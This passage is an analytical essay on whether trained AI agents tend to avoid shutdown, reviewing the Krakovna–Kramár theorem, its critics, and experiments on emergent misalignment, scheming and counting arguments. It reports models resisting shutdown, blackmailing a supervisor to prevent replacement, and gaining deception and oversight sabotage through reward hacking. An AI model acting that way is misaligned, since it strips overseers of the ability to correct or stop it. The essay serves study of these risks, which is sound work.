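Suppose engineers train an agent on a reward function θ\*, and the agent learns a goal. Krakovna and Kramár represent this goal by a reward function θ, which may differ from θ\*. They divide states into those the agent visited during training and those it didn't. The training-compatible goal set contains every goal for which the trained agent's action is optimal in each visited state.

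Their example is *CoinRun*, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left end of a level, dodges obstacles and gets a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin is always at the right end. A goal of reaching the coin fits this training, and so does a goal of reaching the end of the level, because the two never come apart. Levels with the coin somewhere else are among the unvisited states. (An agent that behaves well in training only to gain power later also has a training-compatible goal.)

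Krakovna and Kramár took the example from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, who moved the coin after training and found that the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. A later experiment in *CoinRun* (2023) gave a similar result. After training on 100,000 levels, an agent got the randomly placed coin in 59 per cent of new levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.5 per cent, so the trained agent was mostly collecting coins that happened to be on its way.

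### What the theorem assumes

The theorem is about an agent in a state, s_new, that it never visited in training. One action always leads to shutdown, a final state that the agent never visited either. All its other actions keep it running. Krakovna and Kramár argue that most training-compatible goals make the agent avoid shutdown here, under the following assumptions.

| Assumption | What it does in the argument |
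|---|---|
| The agent learns a goal, equivalent to a reward function over states | Gives the permutations something to rearrange |
| The agent acts optimally on this goal, both in training and in the new state | Connects the goal to behaviour |
| Every training-compatible goal is equally likely | Turns a share of goals into a probability |
| There are finitely many states and actions | Keeps the setting of the 2022 theorem |
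| No reward is negative | Excludes goals for which running is a cost |
| The discount rate γ is high enough | Lets a reward that the agent collects repeatedly outweigh a single payment |
| The agent can't get from s_new to any state it visited in training | Makes the new situation entirely new |

All of these except the second are on the authors' own list of simplifications, which they would like future work to relax or test.

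### Swapping shutdown with a place to stay

The proof compares shutdown with recurrent states, which are states that the agent can keep returning to with certainty. The agent enters shutdown once and collects its reward once, but it can collect a recurrent state's reward on every visit. Let V be the expected number of visits to a recurrent state s_rec, with each visit discounted by how late it comes:

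$$V=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\,\mathbf{1}(s_t=s_{\text{rec}})\right]$$

The symbol **1** equals 1 when the agent is in s_rec at time *t* and 0 otherwise. If s_rec is a room next to s_new where the agent can stay forever, V is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

The proof requires V to be above 1. This means γ must be above about 0.82 for a room ten steps away, and above about 0.97 for a room a hundred steps away. As γ approaches 1, V grows without limit for every recurrent state the agent can reach, so V exceeds 1 for more of them.

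Now take a training-compatible goal that makes shutdown strictly better than staying on, and write r for its rewards. The reward for shutdown must be more than the agent could collect by going to s_rec and returning there forever. Swapping the rewards of the two states reverses the comparison:

$$r(s_{\text{shutdown}})>V\,r(s_{\text{rec}})\ge r(s_{\text{rec}})\;\;\Longrightarrow\;\;V\,r(s_{\text{shutdown}})>r(s_{\text{rec}})$$

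On the right-hand side, the agent would receive shutdown's old reward repeatedly in s_rec but the smaller reward only once by shutting down, so it stays on. Krakovna and Kramár conclude that the new goal is also training-compatible, because the agent visited neither state in training.

If *n* recurrent states qualify, there are *n* such swaps. No two produce the same goal, because each swap gives a different state the highest reward among the qualifying states. The conditions for retargetability hold, so by Turner and Tadepalli's theorem, at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals make the agent avoid shutdown, ignoring ties.

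For example, suppose three rooms adjoin s_new, the agent can stay in any of them, and γ is 0.9. Let the rewards for shutdown and the three rooms be 100, 5, 2 and 1 in some order, which gives 24 arrangements. Shutdown has the 100 in six of them, and the agent shuts down because the best room is worth only 10 × 5 = 50. The agent stays on in the other 18. This 18-to-6 split matches the three-to-one ratio that the theorem guarantees. With 99 rooms, at most 1 per cent of the goals would favour shutdown.

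### One payment against many

The guarantee usually far understates how often the agent stays on. If the rewards are 8, 4, 2 and 1, the agent stays on in all 24 arrangements, because even a shutdown reward of 8 is less than a room worth 40. If the four rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the probability that shutdown is best is only 1 in 4,000.

Most of this comes from the rule that the agent receives the shutdown reward only once. In the 2019 paper's example, a robot that shuts down stays in that state and collects its reward at every step. If shutdown worked that way here, it would be best in one draw out of four. The number of rooms explains the drop to one in four, and receiving the shutdown reward once instead of at every step explains the rest.

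The ban on negative rewards matters for the same reason. If the four rewards are −1, −2, −3 and −4, the agent shuts down in all 24 arrangements, because shutting down gives a single reward of −4 at worst, while even the best room gives −10 in total. Adding 5 to every reward gives 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the agent stays on in all 24. When an agent runs forever whatever it does, adding a constant to every reward leaves its choices unchanged. Once it can stop, the constant determines whether continuing to run raises or lowers its total reward. Under Krakovna and Kramár's assumption, running never lowers the total, and this holds before any rewards are permuted. That may be realistic for many systems, but a designer who wants an agent to accept shutdown might well train it to assign negative reward to running after a shutdown request.

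### A condition in the other direction

Krakovna and Kramár argue that unvisited states can be swapped freely because their values don't change the rewards the agent received in training. But whether an action was optimal also depends on the alternatives the agent passed up.

Suppose a robot in training could stay at its desk for a reward of 1 per step or enter a storeroom it couldn't leave. It always stayed at its desk. Later, in a new building, it can shut down or enter the same storeroom. A goal that gives 100 to shutdown and 0 to the storeroom fits the training, provided the robot couldn't reach shutdown from its desk. Training rules out the goal with those two rewards swapped, because a robot with that goal would have left its desk for the storeroom at once.

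The proof seems to need the swapped states to be unreachable from the training states. The paper's stated assumption is the reverse, that the training states are unreachable from s_new. *CoinRun* meets both conditions because each level is separate. But the theorem doesn't cover an agent that could have entered the new situation during training and didn't, because the fact that it stayed out is evidence about what it values there.

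### What "probable" and "predictive" mean

The terms "probable" and "predictive" in the paper's title come from Rohin Shah, who was looking for a notion of an AI system's "objective" that could support arguments about risk. He calls a notion probable if there is a good argument that the systems people build will have an objective of that kind. He calls it predictive if people can use the fact that a system has such an objective, together with its behaviour in training, to predict important parts of its behaviour in new situations.

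Shah couldn't find a notion that was both probable and predictive. A function that only explains an agent's behaviour in training is probable but not predictive, because many functions explain that behaviour and imply different behaviour elsewhere. Krakovna and Kramár call these functions training-compatible goals. They answer that the goals can imply different choices in nearly every other situation and still mostly imply the same choice about shutdown. When Turner challenged the result, Krakovna gave the same defence but conceded that the full set of these goals doesn't predict how a network will generalise.

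The answer is logically sound. If 99 of 100 equally likely goals lead an agent to avoid shutdown, we can expect it to avoid shutdown without knowing which goal it has. The word "can" in the title is also fair, given the assumptions. The remaining question is whether the goals are even roughly equally likely.

### Equal weights among the survivors

In this model, training only removes goals and leaves the relative likelihoods of the rest unchanged. If one goal was a thousand times as likely as another before training, and both fit the training, it is still a thousand times as likely afterwards. The random-goals objection therefore still applies, but only to the remaining goals, which include every arrangement of values over the unvisited states.

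The weights needn't be exactly equal. With three rooms, the n/k bound implies that staying on is still more likely than shutting down as long as each swapped goal is more than a third as likely as the original. Equal weights also need a definition, because there are infinitely many reward functions. Thorstad suggests in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* capping the rewards and rounding them off, which leaves a finite set.

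According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the theorem "moves the idealization from optimality to training-compatibility rather than discharging it". This is slightly generous to the theorem, which still requires the agent to act optimally on whatever goal it has learned. The paper also notes that the result is analytic, not experimental, and leaves open whether today's leading systems represent shutdown as undesirable at all.

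Turner was much harsher. He thought the assumption of a uniform draw was already known to describe trained networks poorly, and gave the example of a network that steers a mouse through mazes. In training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares in the top-right corner. A goal that fits this training can take any form in other mazes, such as rewarding only the bottom-left square. The vast majority of such goals have nothing to do with cheese or the top right, so someone who believed in the uniform draw would have given almost no probability to the network heading for the top right and sometimes for the cheese, as it did. Turner had predicted roughly this behavior before he saw the results, based on the informal idea that networks come to pursue obvious correlates of past reward.

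*CoinRun* supports him, although Krakovna and Kramár use it to illustrate their own argument. Under a uniform draw, an agent in a level with a displaced coin should value arbitrary spots, such as the top of the third crate. The trained agents instead ran to the end of the level, one of the two obvious simple goals. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Shah and colleagues, reports a result even harder to reconcile with free permutation. After training on levels where the coin appeared anywhere in the rightmost fifth, the agent went for coins anywhere in the level, so training determined how it responded to coins in places where it had never seen one.

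Krakovna agreed that learning a goal from the training-compatible set was a strong assumption, and said she had standard reinforcement learning in mind, not language models. She also thought that Turner's obvious correlates were themselves training-compatible goals in a broad sense, and that an agent pursuing them would still tend somewhat to seek power, because power goes along with a lot of past reward. This seems plausible. Both simple goals in *CoinRun*, for example, require the agent to keep running until it gets somewhere. But this argument relies on what the likely goals have in common, and the permutations add nothing to it. Turner still expected agents to converge on seeking power, but he didn't think this theorem gave a valid reason to expect it.

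They also disagreed about whether a network has a goal in the sense the theorem requires. Turner doubted that a trained network represents a reward function internally and maximizes it. Another participant replied that the theorem doesn't need this, because a policy can be optimal for some reward function without containing anything that looks like one. Krakovna accepted that reading. It answers Turner's objection but makes the uniform draw stranger, because the reward functions being drawn then describe behaviour rather than anything inside the network. Turner said in the same exchange that he regretted the thousands of hours he had spent on the power-seeking work and sometimes fantasised about retracting one or both of his papers.

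### When values carry over

Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* objects to the same premise. As in his example of the old lady, he denies that having more ways to do wrong makes wrongdoing much more likely. Someone who finds an unattended albino snake could steal it, kill it or use it to scare children, but most people would walk away because they have learned about theft and cruelty from other cases. Thorstad thinks leading AI systems do something similar. They learn to represent features such as *snake* and *theft*, so he thinks a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

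Suppose that with probability *q* an agent carries over something from training that makes it accept shutdown, and that otherwise its values for the unvisited states are drawn uniformly at random. The number of rooms affects only the second case, so the chance that the agent avoids shutdown is at most 1 − *q* however many rooms there are. With 99 rooms and *q* at 0.9, that chance is about 10 per cent, compared with at least 99 per cent under the uniform draw alone.

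But carrying values over doesn't guarantee that they are the right values. The *CoinRun* agents generalised consistently and still missed the coin. In the snake example, suppose the owner was present at every chance to steal during training. "Don't steal" and "don't steal in front of the owner" would both fit that training, but they differ when a snake is unattended. Similarly, an agent that had learned to accept short pauses might have learned to do as its operators ask, or only that pauses don't stop it from finishing its task. In each pair, both rules are simple, and having more rooms to go to doesn't make either more likely. Which one an agent learns depends on the training and on the network's inductive biases.

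It isn't obvious how the *CoinRun* training would affect an agent's response to an off switch. Hitting an obstacle ends the level without a reward, which might teach the agent to avoid endings, but reaching the coin also ends the level, which might teach it to seek them.

Thorstad expects such mistakes to become rarer and less extreme as systems train on a wider range of situations. Langosco and colleagues found some evidence for this, since their agent ran past the coin less often when more of the training levels had the coin in a random place. Thorstad also argues that any current language model can explain why it would be a mistake to hoard keys and ignore the chests they open. This argument is weaker, because an agent can understand very well what people want and use that understanding for other ends.

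Thorstad accepts that ordinary training may include few shutdown requests and few situations with catastrophic stakes, and that adding plenty of both might make systems safer. In the theorem's terms, shutdown would then be among the visited states, where its value is no longer free. But he objects that the model only assumes that such situations are far enough from ordinary training to cause serious misbehaviour. He adds that Krakovna and Kramár don't argue that shutdown choices of this kind are common, or that they would come up when an agent was about to cause a catastrophe.

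### Small changes instead of a new world

Krakovna later worked on the opposite case, in which the new situation closely resembles the old one. In *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) start with an agent that shuts down and ask whether it still will after a small change to its environment. The starting agent may be safe for an uninteresting reason. In one example they mention, the agent gets a negative reward everywhere except in shutdown, where it gets 0, so it shuts down as soon as it can.

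They measure how similar two states are by comparing their rewards and then, recursively, the states that each one leads to. Suppose every policy within ε of optimal reaches shutdown in fewer than N steps on average. Then in any sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of optimal does so in fewer than N + 1 steps, with one exception. The exception is an environment with a "playing dead" state, which is almost indistinguishable from shutdown but offers a small chance of escape at each step. An optimal agent takes that chance and eventually gets out. (In their example, the change also redirects every route to real shutdown into the playing-dead state, so no policy could have shut down properly. The agent isn't choosing a fake shutdown over a real one.)

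The two theorems reach opposite conclusions because they treat new states differently. In the 2023 theorem, the value of an unvisited state is unrelated to anything the agent has seen. The 2024 theorem requires a state that resembles an old one to have nearly the same reward, so a swap between shutdown and an attractive room counts as a large change, which the result doesn't cover. Neither theorem helps to decide which treatment fits a given system, because that depends on how the system's training generalises.

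The later result also has limits, which Gunter and colleagues describe. The changes it permits may be too small to matter in practice. An agent can count as safe even if it resists shutdown for a while and gives in later, possibly too late. Giving every action a tiny chance of switching the agent off would make any agent count as "safe", but nobody would accept that as a solution.

They also prove a version for a fixed policy, such as a language model. It bounds how fast the probability of shutting down can fall as the model's inputs move away from the ones in testing, with distance measured by the model's internal representations. A more capable model will be better at telling a test from real use, so its representations of the two will be further apart, and the bound will guarantee less.

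## Language models: imitation, reward training and prompts

Developers first train a language model to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast amount of text. This stage, called pretraining, is a form of imitation learning, which is Turner's main example of a procedure that a utility function can't retarget. He thought imitation far less likely to end in catastrophe, because it favours the reasonable behaviour in its data over extreme plans that require a lot of power.

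But the parameter in the 2022 theorem needn't be a utility function, and changing the training data easily retargets an imitator. Suppose that, when someone tells them to stop, 90 per cent of the people in a collection of text comply, 5 per cent argue and 5 per cent run away. A perfect imitator would respond in the same proportions, and if an editor swapped "comply" and "run away" throughout the text, it would run away 90 per cent of the time. The orbit contains three versions of the text, and in two of them the imitator usually doesn't comply. The theorem therefore gives a two-to-one tendency against complying, which is useless for predicting this imitator, because people wrote only one of the three versions. The random-goals objection applies here even though the parameter is a collection of text and not a goal.

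Models trained by imitation can also learn unsafe behavior from their data, and human writing often shows people protecting themselves and each other. Fortune (2026) reports University of California experiments in which AI models acted to preserve other models, more often when they knew of other models in the scenario. One suggested explanation is that the models reproduce a protective instinct found in human data. If so, they would resist shutdown because they imitate people who protect themselves, whether or not staying on served any goal.

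An Anthropic experiment raises a similar possibility. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* recounts how Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Most of the models Anthropic tested still blackmailed the supervisor when the researchers gave them no explicit goal and said that the replacement system had the same priorities. Retargeting an assigned goal can't explain the blackmail in those cases, because the models had no assigned goal. The researchers suspected a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning and suspicion of the set-up.

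### How far a reward can move an imitator

After pretraining, developers usually train the model further, often by reinforcement learning. The reward then becomes a targeting parameter. Many methods also penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. Let π₀(y) be the starting model's probability of giving the answer *y*, r(y) the reward for that answer, and β the strength of the penalty. By a standard result, the best trade-off between reward and penalty is

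$$\pi(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_0(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}}$$

When β is very large, the model remains an imitator, and when β is near 0, it behaves like a maximizer restricted to answers the starting model might give. If all answers start out equally likely, the formula reduces to Boltzmann choice with temperature β.

Suppose the imitator that complies 90 per cent of the time is trained with a reward of 1 for one of the three behaviours and 0 for the others. With β at 1, rewarding "run away" raises its probability only from 5 to 12.5 per cent, and the model still complies 83 per cent of the time. Compliance is the most likely behaviour under all three possible rewards. With β at 0.1, the model does what is rewarded more than 99.9 per cent of the time, so two of the three rewards make another behaviour more likely than compliance. The most likely behaviour under those two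 rewards switches at a β of about 0.35.

Reward training can therefore create an orbit-level tendency that the imitator didn't have, at least with respect to rewards. But the formula describes the ideal result of training. A real run may never try a behaviour that the starting model almost never produces, as with the Q-learner that had a trillion actions.

### Swapping the rewards for right and wrong answers

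The simplest permutation of a language model's reward exchanges the rewards for two kinds of answer. OpenAI researchers Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) came close to testing this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They used reinforcement learning to train the reasoning model o3-mini on computer code, health, law and car maintenance. In each area, one automatic grader rewarded accurate answers and another rewarded inaccurate ones. All the models learned to get close to the maximum reward except the one trained to give wrong health advice. Swapping the rewards therefore redirected the model easily within these narrow areas.

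The researchers then tested the models on 44 unrelated prompts, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. In many cases, rewarding inaccurate answers in one area led the model to give misaligned answers to these prompts. The effect was stronger in a version of o3-mini without safety training. The researchers report no such effect from rewarding accurate answers.

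Here the model's apparent character also changed, whereas an exact swap would have changed only the accuracy of its advice. Wang and colleagues got similar results when they trained GPT-4o on examples of bad advice. To find the cause, they used a tool that breaks the model's internal activity into 2.1 million features, and found one they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned versions behave better. In the reinforcement-learning experiments, some models mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

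This supports a role-play reading, in which the model adopted a kind of character it knew from its training text. On this reading, the model need not have worked out that power would help it give bad advice. The experiment provides little evidence about power in any case, because only about 11 per cent of the prompts concerned power-seeking, and an answer that merely expressed a wish for more power didn't count as misaligned.

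The results are evidence against the idea that all permuted goals are equally likely, because training seems to have moved the model towards a recognisable type of character. That supports the random-goals objection but isn't reassuring, since training in one bad setting affected behaviour far outside that setting. Developers are unlikely to reward wrong answers deliberately. They are more likely to reward a model by mistake for exploiting flaws in the tests of its code. When the researchers studied this on real coding tasks, they found no broad misalignment, but more deception and more sabotage of oversight.

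### One model through three stages of training

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) follows a single training process instead of comparing rewards. It studies OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model whose developers released intermediate versions. After pretraining, the developers trained it on example answers, then on preference data, and finally by reinforcement learning with an automatic checker that rewards verifiably correct answers, for example in maths and coding.

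The researchers gave 16 versions the same 76 tasks from the benchmark InstrumentalEval, which covers behaviours such as shutdown avoidance, self-replication and deception. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer showed the behaviour being tested, and Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge the answers again as a check.

| Stage | Answers showing the behaviour | Tasks gained since the first stage | Tasks lost since the first stage | Agreement between judges |
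|---|---|---|---|---|
| After example answers | 25.0% | – | – | 75.0% |
| After preference data | 38.2% | 18 | 8 | 64.5% |
| Step 200 of reinforcement learning | 46.1% | 22 | 6 | 55.3% |
| Final version | 11.8% | 3 | 13 | 88.2% |

The rate rose early in reinforcement learning and then fell below its starting level. In a larger version of the model, it fell from 35.5 to 22.4 per cent between the first and last stages, but the researchers didn't test the stages in between. They suggest that a reward for correct maths or code gives a model little direct incentive to acquire resources or preserve itself.

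The rise and fall seem to depend almost entirely on GPT-4o's judgement, so the agreement between the judges, which Alparslan and colleagues call moderate, is weaker support than it looks. At the first and last stages, the agreement rate is exactly 100 per cent minus GPT-4o's rate, and the average gap between the two judges' scores equals GPT-4o's average score. Both would be true if Gemini had given every answer a score of 0. The averages over all 16 versions are close to the same pattern.

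The fall could also mean that the model became less likely to express such plans without becoming less inclined towards them, as the researchers note. They limited answers to 1,024 tokens, so a model that had learned to reason at greater length might have reached that limit before it proposed anything. Some of the tasks also encourage the behaviour they test for. In one, the model helps to organise a climate conference that sceptics might disrupt, and the prompt includes a request for any steps that people might not immediately notice.

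Even if the fall is real, it comes from one kind of reward. It is evidence against assuming that reinforcement learning always increases such behaviour, but Turner's criterion for training concerns the effect of permuting the reward, which nobody did here.

### Preference data and written principles

In the middle stage, the developers used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers, one marked as better. The natural permutation is to swap which answer is marked as better in every pair. In the ideal case, this reverses the sign of the implied reward, though the result still depends on the starting model, π₀.

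No model in the OLMo experiment had its marks exchanged. The rate rose by 13 percentage points after this stage, and Alparslan and colleagues think preference training may increase such behaviour more persistently than reinforcement learning. The evidence is thin. If each of the 26 changed tasks had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8 would have occurred about 8 per cent of the time. The result also comes from only one set of preferences, so it doesn't show what effect most sets would have.

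A company can also write down principles for a model's character and train the model to follow them. One permutation would swap the priority of two principles, so that finishing a task ranked above accepting correction, or the reverse. Such a swap could easily favour the model staying on, though a careful company is unlikely to make it by accident.

The company may be less certain about what its training data will teach. In one experiment in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it generate sequences of numbers. They discarded any sequence containing one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining sequences could still make a model misaligned. Someone can therefore read the data and deliberately choose to train on it without knowing which setting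 they have chosen.

### Goals written in the prompt

A prompt can redirect a model without further training. In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) tested several versions of Qwen3 on the InstrumentalEval scenarios, ending each prompt with one of two short instructions. The first was for the model to prioritize completing its objective without interruption and to preserve its ability to act. The second was to be transparent and comply with human overrides.

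The larger instruction-trained version showed instrumental behaviour in 81.7 per cent of its answers with the first ending and in 2.8 per cent with the second. These figures correspond to 58 and 2 answers out of 71, although the benchmark has 76 scenarios. The gap was 79 percentage points, compared with 35 for the model of the same size that had only been pretrained. This fits the idea that further training makes an imitator easier to redirect.

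Swapping the two endings changes the behaviour in both directions, so a count over these two prompts is tied. The endings are also instructions to do, or not do, much of what the judge looks for, so the experiment tests obedience more than whether ordinary goals lead to power-seeking. It has no condition without an ending to show what the model does by default. A test closer to the theorem would assign the model many ordinary goals, swap which outcomes they favour, and count how often it sought power.

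*Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes a test in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models an ordinary goal, solving a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models were told that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Three of the most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 (all since replaced by newer models), avoided shutdown and went on to answer later problems between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Stating that this instruction took priority over all others reduced Grok 4's rate to 2 per cent.

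DeepMind's interpretability team thought the original instructions were ambiguous, because they asked the model both to finish the problems and to allow itself to be shut down. In a similar set-up, the team ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each of several instructions. The model complied immediately in 7 per cent of runs with no advance instruction about shutdown, in 84 per cent when told in advance to comply, and in every run when told clearly which instruction took priority and how to comply. It still complied every time when also told that a newer model would replace it. The team counted even a brief look around as a failure to comply, so the model did not necessarily sabotage the 93 per cent of runs in which it failed to comply immediately without advance instruction.

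The model's written reasoning supports the team's interpretation. After the advance instruction, the reasoning in 89 per cent of the non-compliant runs included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. The model also complied every time the shutdown came after it had finished the problems. The team concluded that the set-up was too ambiguous to provide much evidence of a drive to survive, but didn't rule out a mild preference for staying on.

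In the discussion that followed, one participant distinguished a model that avoids shutdown because its current task requires it from a model that has survival as a goal in every context. Another replied that the first kind is enough to cause concern. If a model can complete nearly every task more easily while it is running, it could conclude in each new conversation that it should avoid shutdown, without having any lasting goal. This is close to the retargetability argument, with the prompt as the parameter. The first participant thought that developers could deal with the first kind far more easily than the second, by stating in the prompt which constraints come first.

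The shutdown tests varied the instructions about shutdown but kept the same kind of task. They show that a prompt can redirect a model towards or away from shutdown, but not what share of tasks would lead to resistance.

For prompts, however, companies can estimate the prior instead of guessing it, by sampling the prompts that people actually write. They can also measure how often each kind leads to harmful behavior. Users, businesses and attackers all choose prompts, so companies can't assume that one careful designer wrote them all, and even rare kinds of prompts get used. If one prompt in a million led to harmful power-seeking and people sent a billion prompts a day, it would happen a thousand times a day. These prompts aren't random, so the random-goals objection is correct on that point, but this kind of danger doesn't depend on most prompts being bad.

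### Does moral understanding keep a model safe?

Thorstad thinks many fears about badly chosen goals assume that a system will carry out its goals without understanding them. His example comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who imagined a superintelligent system with the goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible. The system gives every living person tumours because this is the fastest way to run medical trials. Thorstad gave GPT-4o the same goal and asked it to suppose that it was superintelligent. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider giving people tumours, it refused and explained that the point was to save lives and prevent suffering.

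If a model interprets a prompt in this way, the stated goal doesn't fully determine what it does. Changing the goal doesn't change what the model treats as acceptable, so a count over stated goals may be weak evidence about its behaviour. This is a good reason not to treat language models as maximizers of whatever goal the prompt names. The effect of clearer instructions in the shutdown tests also fits Thorstad's view, at least for models that complied once told which instruction took priority.

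GPT-4o's answer is weaker evidence about what a model would do, because the question was pointed and nothing was at stake. The answer also depends on training that someone can change. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When they then asked it for ten quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The model could presumably still identify these as wrong. This knowledge may even have made the change easier, because training on bad advice in one area could push the model towards a general concept of bad behaviour that it had already learned.

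About 200 examples of harmless answers were enough to suppress the misalignment that came from training on insecure code. A developer has to notice the misalignment before correcting it, and the toxic persona feature sometimes revealed it before the model's answers to the test prompts did.

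## The counting argument for scheming

Developers can correct misalignment only if they notice it. A scheming model behaves well in training to gain power later, so it would try to pass any test it recognised. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) puts the chance that ordinary training produces such a model at about 25 per cent, assuming the model is somewhat better than human-level, has coherent goals, understands how people train it, and learns from varied, long tasks. Carlsmith thinks much of the case for expecting schemers rests on a counting argument, which holds that a kind of outcome is likely because more possibilities lead to it.

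### Four kinds of well-behaved model

Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during an episode, which is roughly the stretch of time over which training pushes the model to do well. Carlsmith compares four kinds of model that would get a high reward:

- A "training saint" wants what the developers reward, which is gold coins in this episode.
- A model with a misgeneralised goal wants something that nearly always comes with the coins, such as round gold objects.
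- A reward seeker wants the reward itself.
- A schemer wants something in the longer term and collects coins because a high reward now will help it gain power later.

A saint, a misgeneralised model and a reward seeker each need a fairly specific goal, but a schemer could have many different goals, such as maximising paperclips, staples or happiness over all time. Possible schemers therefore outnumber possible non-schemers among the models that do well in training, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

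The argument assumes that scheming would serve all these long-term goals, which Carlsmith doubts. Training might keep changing a model's goals no matter how well the model behaves, or the model might expect to gain too little power later for scheming to be worthwhile.

### The strict and hazy versions

Carlsmith's "strict counting argument" moves directly from "there are more schemers" to "training probably produces a schemer". He doesn't rely on it, because it treats training as equally likely to pick any individual model. He compares this to guessing where Bob went for dinner. Bob's area may have ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but if he prefers Mexican food, he may well have gone to a Mexican restaurant. If we don't know his taste, we may be tempted to spread our guesses over cuisines instead of restaurants.

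Training might easily overcome even a huge ratio, but only if it removes schemer-like goals faster than other goals. Carlsmith imagines that schemer-like goals outnumber the others by 2¹⁰⁰ to one, and that each step of training can at least halve the set of possible goals. A hundred steps could then be enough, and a large training run may have more than a million. But a step that halves both groups leaves the ratio at 2¹⁰⁰, and the counting argument starts from the premise that models with either kind of goal get a high reward.

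The main difference Carlsmith suggests is the extra reasoning that a schemer has to do. Before it collects any coins, it must work out that collecting them serves its real goal. In his rough example, this takes ten of the 10,000 computing steps that a model can perform in sequence, or 0.1 per cent. He thinks this disadvantage probably outweighs any advantage schemers get from having simpler goals, but that both effects could be too small to matter.

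The "hazy" counting argument does influence Carlsmith. There seem to be lots of ways for a model to become a schemer and still get a high reward, so without a strong reason to think that training avoids them, scheming deserves substantial weight. The number of goals still matters, though not through any formula. A model could also behave well because it wants its developers to get a raise, but Carlsmith wouldn't give that possibility similar weight, because so few goals lead to it. He admits that the argument is informal and unprincipled, and sees it mainly as a move towards agnosticism. The argument is hard to refute and hard to use because "substantial weight" could mean 5 per cent or 50.

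### The same count applied to overfitting

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) replied to Carlsmith with a parallel argument about overfitting. A network overfits if it gets its training examples right but fails on new ones. To generalise, a network has to learn a fairly specific function, whereas an overfitted network can do almost anything on new examples. On this argument, there are more ways to overfit than to generalise, so we should expect training to produce networks that overfit.

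Belrose and Pope give the example of a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. About 10 to the power of 430,096,561 functions give the right answer to all 992 training problems. Only about one in 10 to the power of 185 million of these also gets more than half of the other problems right. Counting functions would therefore lead us to expect that the network would almost certainly fail to generalise, yet it did generalise. Belrose and Pope add that wider networks can express more functions, so by this argument they should overfit more, but in practice they usually generalise better.

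Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but generalize badly. Tom Goldstein and colleagues produced such networks by rewarding them for doing badly on held-out examples. These "poisoned" networks got nearly perfect scores on their training data but less than 53 per cent on a test where guessing would give 50. Ordinary training could have ended at one of these networks, but it reached 98.5 per cent on the same test.

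Belrose and Pope argue that both counting arguments rely on the principle of indifference, whose results depend on how we divide up the possibilities, as the Dreamland example showed for shutdown. They say the principle works for dice and coins only because people make them to be fair. They see no similar reason to expect training to be equally likely to produce each function or each goal.

A defender could answer that the principle of indifference applies to goals but not to functions. Michael Huemer restricts the principle to whatever is most fundamental in the explanation, and a model's goal might explain its behaviour. This answer would make most sense if a network had a separate slot for its goal, and changing what was in the slot redirected everything else. Belrose and Pope doubt that training produces such slots, because a network that specialises in its task usually does better than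 one made of reusable parts. They regard talk of goals as a way of describing patterns in behaviour. If they are right, a list of possible goals is a poor guide to the possible results of training. But a model without a goal slot could still learn patterns of behaviour that amount to scheming, so this objection to the count doesn't show that schemers are rare.

They also give a hazy version of the parallel argument. There seem to be many ways to overfit, so without some further reason to discount overfitting, we should have given it substantial weight, and experiments have since shown that expecting it would have been wrong. This does less damage to the counting argument than the reply to the strict version, because it was reasonable to take overfitting seriously before anyone had run the experiments, which then provided the reason to discount it. The equivalent evidence about scheming would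 have to come from models that are able to scheme.

Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Their criticism of the counting argument can't support such a low figure by itself, because removing one reason to expect scheming doesn't show that scheming is unlikely. They also briefly give reasons to think it is unlikely. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, while a schemer must change its behaviour sharply when it notices subtle signs that it could escape.

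### Functions, parameter settings and programs

The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, one of the main proponents of the argument, agreed that counting functions doesn't work, but said he had counted parameter settings, or programs weighted by simplicity.

Suppose a model has five switches, *a* to *e*, each set to 0 or 1, and computes

$$f(x)=x+abc\,(1+d+2e)\,(x^2-x)$$

The training data are the two points (0, 0) and (1, 1). Since x² − x is zero at both points, all 32 settings fit the data perfectly. If any of *a*, *b* and *c* is 0, the model produces the line y = x, and *d* and *e* have no effect. If all three are 1, *d* and *e* determine which of four curves the model produces. For an input of 2, the line gives 2 and the curves give 4, 6, 8 and 10.

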